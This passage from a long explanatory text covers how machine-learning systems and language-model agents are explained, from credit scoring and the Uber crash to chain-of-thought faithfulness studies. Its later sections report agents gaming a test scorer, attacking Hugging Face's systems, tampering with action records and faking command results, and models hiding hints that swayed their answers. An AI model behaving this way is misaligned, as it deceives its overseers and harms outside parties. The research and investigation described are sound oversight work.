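The same rule works for longer chains. Each model in the chain can have its own attribution method, as long as the method's scores add up to the change in that model's output. This helps because the fastest methods usually work for only one type of model, such as decision trees. LIME and similar methods work for any chain, but they must run the whole chain many times. Chen and colleagues tested their rule on a deep network that passed features of handwritten digits to a set of decision trees, and the rule was about ten times faster than the general methods.

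Companies can also use the rule without showing each other their models. In the example, the bank tells the bureau only that *z* received 4.5 points, and the bureau sends back 1.5 and 3. Chen and colleagues simulated this with real data on home loans. They trained one model to produce a fraud score, another to produce a credit score, and a third to serve as the bank's model. Explaining the bank's model alone showed mainly that the two scores were very important. When the researchers passed each score's points back to the model that produced it, they found that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had fallen behind on payments. In practice, the companies would have to agree to cooperate.

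They would also have to use the same baselines, because the choice of baseline changes the answer. Chen and colleagues explain a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man will die within 15 years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex matter a great deal. Compared with other older men, his sex doesn't matter at all and his physical activity matters much more. Both answers are correct, but a doctor advising him would probably prefer the second.

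The rule is an approximation. Two chains that always give the same outputs can receive different attributions if their developers divided the calculation into steps differently. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly for finding faults and suggesting ideas to investigate. For high-stakes decisions they prefer exact methods or readable models, although they point out that neither is feasible when several companies keep their models secret.

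### A score is not a decision

Now suppose the bank refuses a loan only if *s* is greater than 5. The applicant's score is 6, so the bank refuses. The table shows what happens if one input returns to its baseline value while the others stay the same, and how the result would differ with a different limit.

| Input returned to baseline | Credit for the score | New score | Refused at a limit of 5? | At 3.5? | At 1.5? |
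|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late payment (x₁) | 1.5 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unpaid loan (x₂) | 3 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Size of loan (r) | 1.5 | 3 | No | No | Yes |

At a limit of 5, changing any one of the three inputs would have got her the loan, including the late payment, which accounts for only a quarter of her score. At a limit of 3.5, the late payment and the size of the loan still have the same attributions, but only a request for less money would have changed the decision. At 1.5, no single change would have been enough. The attributions are the same in all three cases because they explain the score, which does not depend on the limit.

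The bank could treat the decision as one more model in the chain, with an output of 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. At a limit of 5, the rule for passing on credit would then assign 25% of the refusal to the late payment, 50% to the unpaid loan and 25% to the size of the loan. Exact Shapley values would assign a third to each, because the bank refuses only if all three are present, so whichever is added last gets the full credit. The rule gives the exact Shapley values of the three inputs for the score, so the error comes from applying the limit.

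The applicant would probably learn more from a list of the changes that would have reversed the decision. To write that list, the bank has to run the whole software application, including its limit and any other rules. If a loan officer can overrule the software, the bank also needs a record of what she saw and why she made her decision. Managers at Zara often overrode the software's recommended prices, so explaining the software would not have explained many of the prices in the shops.

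The legal rules on explaining credit decisions also cover more than the model. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that such customers can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complicated formula is not enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the decision's main elements and of the role that a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring, played in it. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had moved duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Credit scoring is in the group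 with the earlier date, so Article 86 may have little effect on lenders before December 2027. In the United States, lenders must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal and cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. If a lender combines a scoring system with human judgment, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. But the lender need not say how each factor counted against the applicant, so the bank in the example could list all three reasons without mentioning that changing any one of them would have been enough.

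### A stage that people can read

Developers can make an application easier to explain by designing it so that people can read what one component passes to the next. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed this way that analyzes three-dimensional scans of the retina. DeepMind developed it with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

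A mapping network turns the scan into a coloured map of the eye by assigning each point to one of 15 categories, which include healthy layers, signs of disease and faults in the image. A referral network then takes only this map as input. It estimates the probability of various diseases and recommends one of four options, from urgent referral to observation only.

The mapping network learned from 877 scans that people had labelled by hand, typically labelling about three of the 128 slices in each scan. The referral network learned from 14,884 scans for which the researchers knew the right decision. On a test with 997 other patients, the system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5%. The two best of eight human experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they had only the scans. Some experts did about as well as the system when they could also see a photograph of the eye and the patient's notes.

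De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network that went straight from the scan to the referral. It was also wrong for 5.5% of patients, so the readable stage did not measurably reduce accuracy. This lends some support to Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate, and it comes from images, where her case is weakest. But only the map is readable, and the networks before and after it are as opaque as any other.

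The map helps to locate errors. If it shows fluid where a doctor can see none, the error is in the mapping network. If the map is right but the referral is wrong, the error is in the referral network. The system also draws several maps of each scan, using separately trained copies of the mapping network. Where the scan is unclear, the maps differ, so a doctor can see which parts are in doubt.

This proved useful when the researchers tried scans from another manufacturer's machine and the share of wrong referrals rose to 46.6%. The maps showed that the mapping network had mistaken unfamiliar-looking structures for extra layers of the retina. The researchers retrained it with 152 labelled scans from the new machine but did not change the referral network. The system then made 4 errors in 116 cases, or 3.4%. With only a single network, they would have seen the same kind of failure without knowing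 its source, and would probably have needed many more scans with known diagnoses to fix it.

The design also blocks some shortcuts. The referral network doesn't receive the scan, so it can't respond to a printed marker in the corner unless the marker changes the map. That could still happen, because the referral network learned from maps that the mapping network had drawn, including any errors typical of a certain machine. De Fauw and colleagues also note that the map gives each point only one label, which may not be enough for other diseases. They tested the system on past patients and did not measure whether doctors who can see the map catch more of the system's mistakes.

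They hoped that a randomised trial would follow, but none seems to have appeared. In 2020 researchers from the same groups reused the tissue maps to predict which patients with a serious disease in one eye would soon develop it in the other. That system also used the original scans, so its predictions no longer depended on the map alone. In 2023 a team that included Moorfields researchers published RETFound, a network trained on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images. Other researchers can adapt it to many diseases with relatively few labelled examples, but it has no readable stage. Researchers in the field seem to have valued that flexibility more than the map.

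### Locating a fault in the software

Developers investigating a failure want to know what to repair. To find out where applications that rely on machine learning usually go wrong, Morovati and colleagues narrowed 447,948 code repositories on GitHub down to 40 open-source applications of this kind. They then read 386 of the problems people had reported. Nearly half of the real bugs affected the machine learning component, and fixing these took larger code changes than fixing the others.

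The other bugs affected the rest of the application, and even a bug that stops the machine learning from working may be outside the machine learning code. In one case, a fault in a server's output channel interfered with a model's training. The researchers counted this as a machine learning bug because of its effect, so their figure of nearly half is the share of bugs that affected the machine learning, not the share located in its code. They also chose popular projects with many resolved reports, which may not be typical of commercial software.

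*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) describes FL4Deep, a tool that can help locate faults. It collects facts about the training data, the network's settings, the training run and the software libraries, and links them in a graph. It then applies rules about common faults to produce a ranked list of suspected faults.

One of their examples is a program from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. The program sorted text into several categories, but its author had chosen a loss function meant for yes-or-no questions and was puzzled by the results. With the software of the time, that choice could also distort the reported accuracy. Suppose there are ten categories and the network gives each of them a probability of 10%. If the software treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, it counts each 10% as a "no". Nine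 of the ten answers are then correct, so the reported accuracy is 90% even though the network has learned nothing about the text. Examining the network's weights would not explain this misleading figure, which comes from the line of code that measures accuracy.

The researchers tested FL4Deep on 100 faulty programs. Its accuracy was 100% for mismatches between the libraries used in training and in the finished product, 84% for problems with data and 69% for wrong loss functions. It was more accurate than four earlier tools for these three types of fault, but not for the other three types in the test.

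Results for such tools depend a lot on the examples used to test them. An earlier tool, DeepLocalize, detected the bug in 34 of 40 faulty programs but identified its cause in only 21. Another, DeepDiagnosis, did better than the tools it was compared with on 56 faulty models from GitHub and Stack Overflow, but worse than all of them on examples that one of those tools had generated.

All these tools look mainly for programming mistakes and poor settings. A network could learn to read the marker from a hospital's scanner even if its code was flawless and its training went smoothly, and the tools would then find nothing. It can be hard even to tell whether a fault exists, since a good classifier also gets some cases wrong.

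Attribution can help trace a fault in the data. Chen and colleagues took a model that predicts deaths from health surveys and changed people's body weights from kilograms to pounds in two rounds of the survey. When they calculated how much body weight contributed to the model's predictions, the result looked much as it had before. When they calculated its contribution to the model's errors, the problem became visible among people who had died, but not among survivors. The model treated a higher body weight as a sign of lower risk, so for survivors the false values only made its correct predictions more confident.

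### How an Uber test car killed a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator behind the wheel was supposed to step in if anything went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's logs to reconstruct what it had done and published its findings in 2019.

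| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg for the first time and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held back from braking for one second |
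| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently |

The car had therefore detected her early enough to stop. One reason it didn't was that each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when it predicted where she would go, even though it had followed her for several seconds. It assumed that an object newly labelled "other" was standing still. Uber had also not designed the system to expect pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk.

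Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because the system sometimes braked hard for dangers that did not exist. During the delay, the system checked the danger and the operator had a chance to react. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash by the end of it, the car only sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, so it was 23 metres from Herzberg when 1.2 seconds remained. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, its speed on reaching her would have been

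√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) ≈ 6.8 metres per second

or about 15 mph. After the delay it was less than 4 metres away, and even hard braking would only have slowed it to about 40 mph. It hit her at 39 mph, having already slowed slightly for a planned turn.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's own computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the original system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. The operator was the last safeguard, but she had been watching a video on her phone. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

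The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture, and criticised Arizona's oversight of such tests. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as another factor.

A saliency map for the network that classified Herzberg would have revealed almost none of this. The changing labels were so dangerous because another part of the software discarded her tracking history whenever they changed. Investigators could work that out without knowing why the network switched between vehicle and bicycle, because the system had logged labels, predicted paths and planned actions in a form people can read. Uber later removed the one-second delay without needing to understand the network any better.

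### Cars that give reasons

Some newer driving systems use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path, which leaves investigators less to examine. Researchers are therefore trying to make such systems produce explanations in words. In 2018 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained one network to drive from video and another to write explanations, for example that the car is slowing down because the light is red. The team tied the writing network to the parts of the image that the driving network was using, so that the explanations would not be mere guesses about the scene.

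The Berkeley researchers also worked on systems that take advice. According to Turek, letting users give a car rules in words made it safer, and it increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Advice can supply knowledge about the world that a network has failed to learn. Whether the added trust is a benefit is harder to judge, since people may trust a car too much.

Critch and Krueger (2020) warn in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that such explanations may not be faithful, and that training a system to write explanations people find convincing in effect trains it to deceive them whenever it makes a mistake.

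Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that Nvidia published in late 2025, writes a short explanation of the causes behind its decision and then plans the car's path. Part of its training rewards it when the explanation and the planned path agree. This discourages the model from writing "stopping for the pedestrian" and then driving on, but it could still write those words and stop when it would have stopped anyway for a lorry ahead. A tester can check for this by removing the pedestrian from a simulated scene, leaving the lorry in place, and seeing whether the car still stops.

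## How is the behaviour of agents built on language models explained?

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, over many steps. At each step, the model writes some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a command for one of the tools. The result of the command becomes part of the input for the next step. Programmers set the order of the components in a bank's chain of scoring models in advance, but an agent chooses its next tool as it goes along and may pass work to other agents, so nobody can diagram the whole process beforehand.

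Agents leave a much larger written record than most networks do. Someone who wants to know why an agent did something can look at its action log, its chain of thought and, with access to the network, internal measurements such as activations.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to a conference. The 8:00 train costs $90, but the agent buys a ticket for the 7:10 at $140. The action log records every command and its result, so it shows that the agent opened the user's calendar, searched for trains and paid, but not why it chose the 7:10. In its chain of thought, the agent wrote that the earlier train was safer because the user had a talk at 10:00. That reason is sensible, but the agent could have written a sensible reason for either train, and it may have chosen the 7:10 because it was listed first.

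The user can find out by repeating the task with one thing changed. She needs many runs, because language models choose their words partly at random. The results might look like this:

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent bought the 7:10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 |
| Talk removed from the calendar | 17 of 20 |
| Order of the trains reversed | 4 of 20 |

Removing the talk hardly changed what the agent bought, while reversing the list changed it a great deal. The chain of thought was therefore not a faithful explanation, although everything in it about the talk was true. This test is often impossible in real work, because an agent that has sent emails or negotiated with other agents can't start again from the same situation.

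Internal measurements can reveal steps that a model never writes down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They had it continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model became much less likely to end the line with "rabbit".

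They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers a single prompt, whereas an agent may write millions of words. Most users of commercial models can't make such measurements because they don't have the weights.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also compared a model's computation with the explanation it gave. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave the sum of 36 and 59 as 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

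The attribution graph showed instead that one group of features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit from the last digits of the two numbers. If the estimate narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95, so the model doesn't have to carry a digit.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, gives separate evidence that language models don't add the way people do. It finds that three other models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and proposes that they add by combining rotations, much as the hand of a clock moves. On a dial with ten positions spaced 36° apart, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The full turn doesn't change the position, so the dial gives only the last digit of the sum.

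Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but learns to do arithmetic separately, by having to get the answers right. When the model explains how it did a sum, it therefore describes what a person would have done. The developer who asked a model why it had suggested certain code, and believed the answer, may have received the same kind of explanation.

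A chain of thought differs from an explanation given afterwards because the model writes it before the answer. If the model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", that text becomes part of its input and can affect what it writes next. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation, but researchers have to test whether it is.

### Answers that depend on an unmentioned hint

In one test, from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and others implied that someone had obtained the answer key without permission. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

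*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it in 25% of its chains of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, models rewarded during training for using such hints came to use them more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

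Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The measure is

faithfulness rate = changed answers with an acknowledged hint / all answers changed to match the hint

The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made the models more likely to mention them. The two studies may also have used different versions of the model and different standards for what counted as an acknowledgement.

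That standard matters a great deal. Young used two automatic methods to judge the same 10,276 chains of thought. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to the phrase search and panel |
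|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data with the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor. A model can mention the professor's opinion and then write that it reached the same answer independently. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the reasoning depended on the professor may not.

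Some of the answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. The remark about an earlier answer changed only 650 of almost 6,000 answers. If 2% of all answers had moved to the hinted option for such reasons, that would account for about 120 of the 650, and those chains of thought would be accurate in not crediting the hint. The low rate of 35.5% is therefore less certain than it looks.

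Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers that users read. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young sees this as suppression, but the hints may be missing simply because the answers are short. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

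### Does an omission make the reasoning useless?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. An explanation can leave out one influence and still correctly describe others. If a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis because a colleague doubts it, then finds a shadow on the scan that settles the question, her report may mention only the shadow. The report is then incomplete, but it still gives one of her actual reasons.

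That is a fair objection to treating every omission as proof that the reasoning is fake, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know about the omitted influence. Young describes work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful ones in fewer than 2%. Its reasoning would have been very informative to an investigator looking for harmful influences, but would have badly misled one who wanted to know how the model solved the puzzles.

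Researchers can also test a chain of thought by changing it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stays the same however much of the reasoning is missing, the model probably didn't need the text. They found that how much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

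*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of "reasoning theater", in which researchers read models' answers from their activations while the models were still writing out their reasoning. Some models had settled on an answer early but kept writing as if it were still undecided. The reasons they wrote after that point can't have produced the answer, though they may still be correct.

Chains of thought may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less informative to people monitoring the model than its predecessor's. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a related worry about looped networks, which pass their activations through the same layers several times before producing the next word. Such a network can do more of its work without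 producing any text. The experts Fortune quotes worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning from its text.

### Which agent made the mistake?

When several agents work together, people often want to know first where things went wrong. Developers call this failure attribution, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to automate it. They define the mistake to look for by what would happen if someone corrected it. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

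Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts.

Suppose a team of agents has to find out how much a museum's ticket price rose between 2015 and 2020. The price went from $15 to $20. At step 2, the browsing agent reads the wrong line of a table and reports a 2015 price of $18. At step 4, the calculating agent subtracts 18 from 20, and at step 5 the writing agent answers "$2". The wrong answer first appears at step 4, but the calculating agent subtracted correctly. With the right price at step 2, the same calculation would have given $5, so the browsing agent made the decisive mistake.

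The definition is harder to apply if there was also a harmless mistake. Suppose the agent in charge misspelled the museum's name at step 1, but the browsing agent found the museum anyway. Zhang and colleagues assume that once someone corrects a mistake, all later steps are adjusted to be correct too. Taken literally, this means the misspelling caused the failure, because a run that is correct from step 1 onwards also succeeds. People therefore still have to judge which mistake was serious enough to cause the failure.

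For their data set, Who&When, Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of agents. The tasks were questions that require steps such as searching the web. Three experts spent 84.3 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes each. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the cases, and they settled these by discussion.

Language models then did the same job in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, it repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. On Magentic-One, a carefully designed system with five agents and long logs, no method got more than 8.8% of the steps right.

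Later methods have done better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model suggest a hidden cause, propose a small correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method identified the right step in 47.5% of the failures from automatically designed systems and 29.3% of those from Magentic-One. But it doesn't rerun the task with the correction, so the prediction may be wrong. These figures also come from models of 2024 and 2025, and current models might do considerably better.

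Even a correct attribution only partly explains a failure. A developer who knows that the browsing agent failed at step 2 knows where to look, but not whether the agent misread the table or the website displayed it badly.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

Explaining behaviour by naming one agent and one step makes little sense when hundreds of agents are involved. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them began to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and had to work out the reasons afterwards.

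OpenAI also invited outside investigators. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their full chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

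METR concluded that the agents in the attack seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the program that scored their work operated, so that they could trick it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had given the obvious explanation in July, that the agents were trying to steal the solutions.

Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, yet for days they kept looking for ways to cheat. The reason would have been hard to see from the action log alone, but it was clear from their chains of thought. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers straight away.

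Several findings support METR's account of the motive. In his summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents that joined the attack most often gave learning how the scorer worked as their reason in their chains of thought. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared computers. Many agents had already concluded that their task was impossible, so searching for a legitimate solution would have been of little use to them. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found nothing there related to the test, although its run also ended soon afterwards.

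The agents' actions therefore fit their written reasons, which is better evidence than the reasons alone. METR also found that the agents showed no interest in falsifying their chains of thought, though at least a fifth were interested in tampering with the record of their actions. Under a broader definition of tampering, the share was around half. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false command results. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

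### How sure were the investigators?

METR was fairly confident that it had seen most of what happened. To check, it looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages from the board. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, and a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts seemed to be missing a small part of what the agent had done. Restarts of the agents' computers appeared to explain some of these gaps, and an unknown number of transcripts seemed to end early.

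The three investigators were less confident about what the transcripts meant. They could not read 1,300 transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise the material. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The model wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators sometimes discovered late, and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description.

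GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR estimates that the model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and an unreleased internal model for the rest. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but they could not rule this out. They were using one opaque system to explain the behaviour of another, and could check only a small part of the result by hand.

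The investigators also could not run an experiment like the one with the train tickets, because OpenAI had locked away the internal model. If the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, fewer should do so after being told truthfully that nobody will check how they got their answers. Without that test, the conclusion about the motive rests on records of a single incident, and METR calls its answers preliminary.

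Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised the terms of the investigation. It covered only 7 to 13 July, although agents had used such message boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. METR says it noted every omission important to its conclusions, but it could quote only 30 passages from the chains of thought word for word and had to paraphrase the others.

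One reader also defended the agents' mistake about the scorer as reasonable, because the published ExploitGym software does check how an agent obtained its answer. The agents were wrong about OpenAI's version of the test, and an investigator who knew only the published version could have made the same mistake when explaining why the agents kept going.

A motive also doesn't explain why the agents were willing to act on it. The test probably contributed, since its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into in the required way, and an impossible task pushes an agent to look for ways to cheat. But OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the question of how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to cover that question, because a company that knows only what its agents were trying to achieve in July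 doesn't know what to change in their training.

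## Do explanations prevent false lessons, and what else does?

METR's investigators had six days and the agents' full chains of thought. Most people who use a network get a confidence score, a few highlighted words or a short paragraph of reasons, and must decide quickly whether to follow its advice. Developers hope such explanations will reduce overreliance, which means following a system's output when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people the same advice with different explanations, or with none.

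### Explanations without content

An old experiment at a library copying machine suggests that people will accept almost any reason. A researcher asked people to let her go first with a few pages. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. That rose to 94% when she said she was in a rush, and to 93% when she said only that she had to make copies, which told them nothing.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. Four out of ten people chose the salad in each group that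 saw explanations, real or empty, compared with none in the group that saw no explanations.

With ten people per group, chance could have produced much of that gap. The salad also wasn't clearly a mistake, since the mother had said she would eat it if avoiding it made a big difference. The experiment is most useful as a warning to researchers that if they compare a real explanation only with no explanation, they can't tell whether the explanation's content had any effect.

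People do not accept every explanation, though. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. People seem to judge a system partly by whether its explanations look reasonable, so they could underestimate a network that relies on a real but unfamiliar sign of disease.

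### Seeing the model and missing its mistake

A simple model that people can read in full avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether such a model also helps people catch errors in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used two facts about each apartment in some versions and eight in others.

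People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had learned something true about it. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have improved their estimates.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted them from how odd the apartment was. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual combination essentially eliminated the difference.

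The allocators at Tapestry made the opposite mistake and too often overruled the formula they could read. In both cases, people knew how the model worked but were not good at judging when it was wrong.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the participants. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

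Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words behind the answer were also highlighted, the figure was 88%.

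On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. On the book reviews, explanations seemed to help even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easy to see.

The same thing happens with language models. In a study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers had prepared its answers using real chatbots, and half of the answers were wrong.

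| What came with the chatbot's answer | People's accuracy when it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Whether explanations or sources are better depends on how often the chatbot is right. If that share is *p*, people's overall accuracy is

78.2 × p + 17.2 × (1 − p) with an explanation

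73.4 × p + 31.8 × (1 − p) with sources

The two scores are equal when *p* is about 75%. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would score 72% with explanations and 69% with sources when using a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. A company that measures only average accuracy could therefore choose explanations, even though they leave its customers less able to catch an error.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. But the links were real and mostly relevant, and invented links might well do harm. Contradictions also helped. People agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but 70% when it contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

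Showing people a model's reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of thought, some with planted errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and those who agreed noticed fewer errors. Participants in a small study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found the reasoning too long and repetitive, and often searched the web to check a step.

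Language models have therefore not changed the main finding, although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the research as conflicting. These experiments mostly use questions with one right answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that overreliance is harder to measure in open-ended conversations, and it counts inappropriately handing over a decision as another form of overreliance.

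### When checking is cheap

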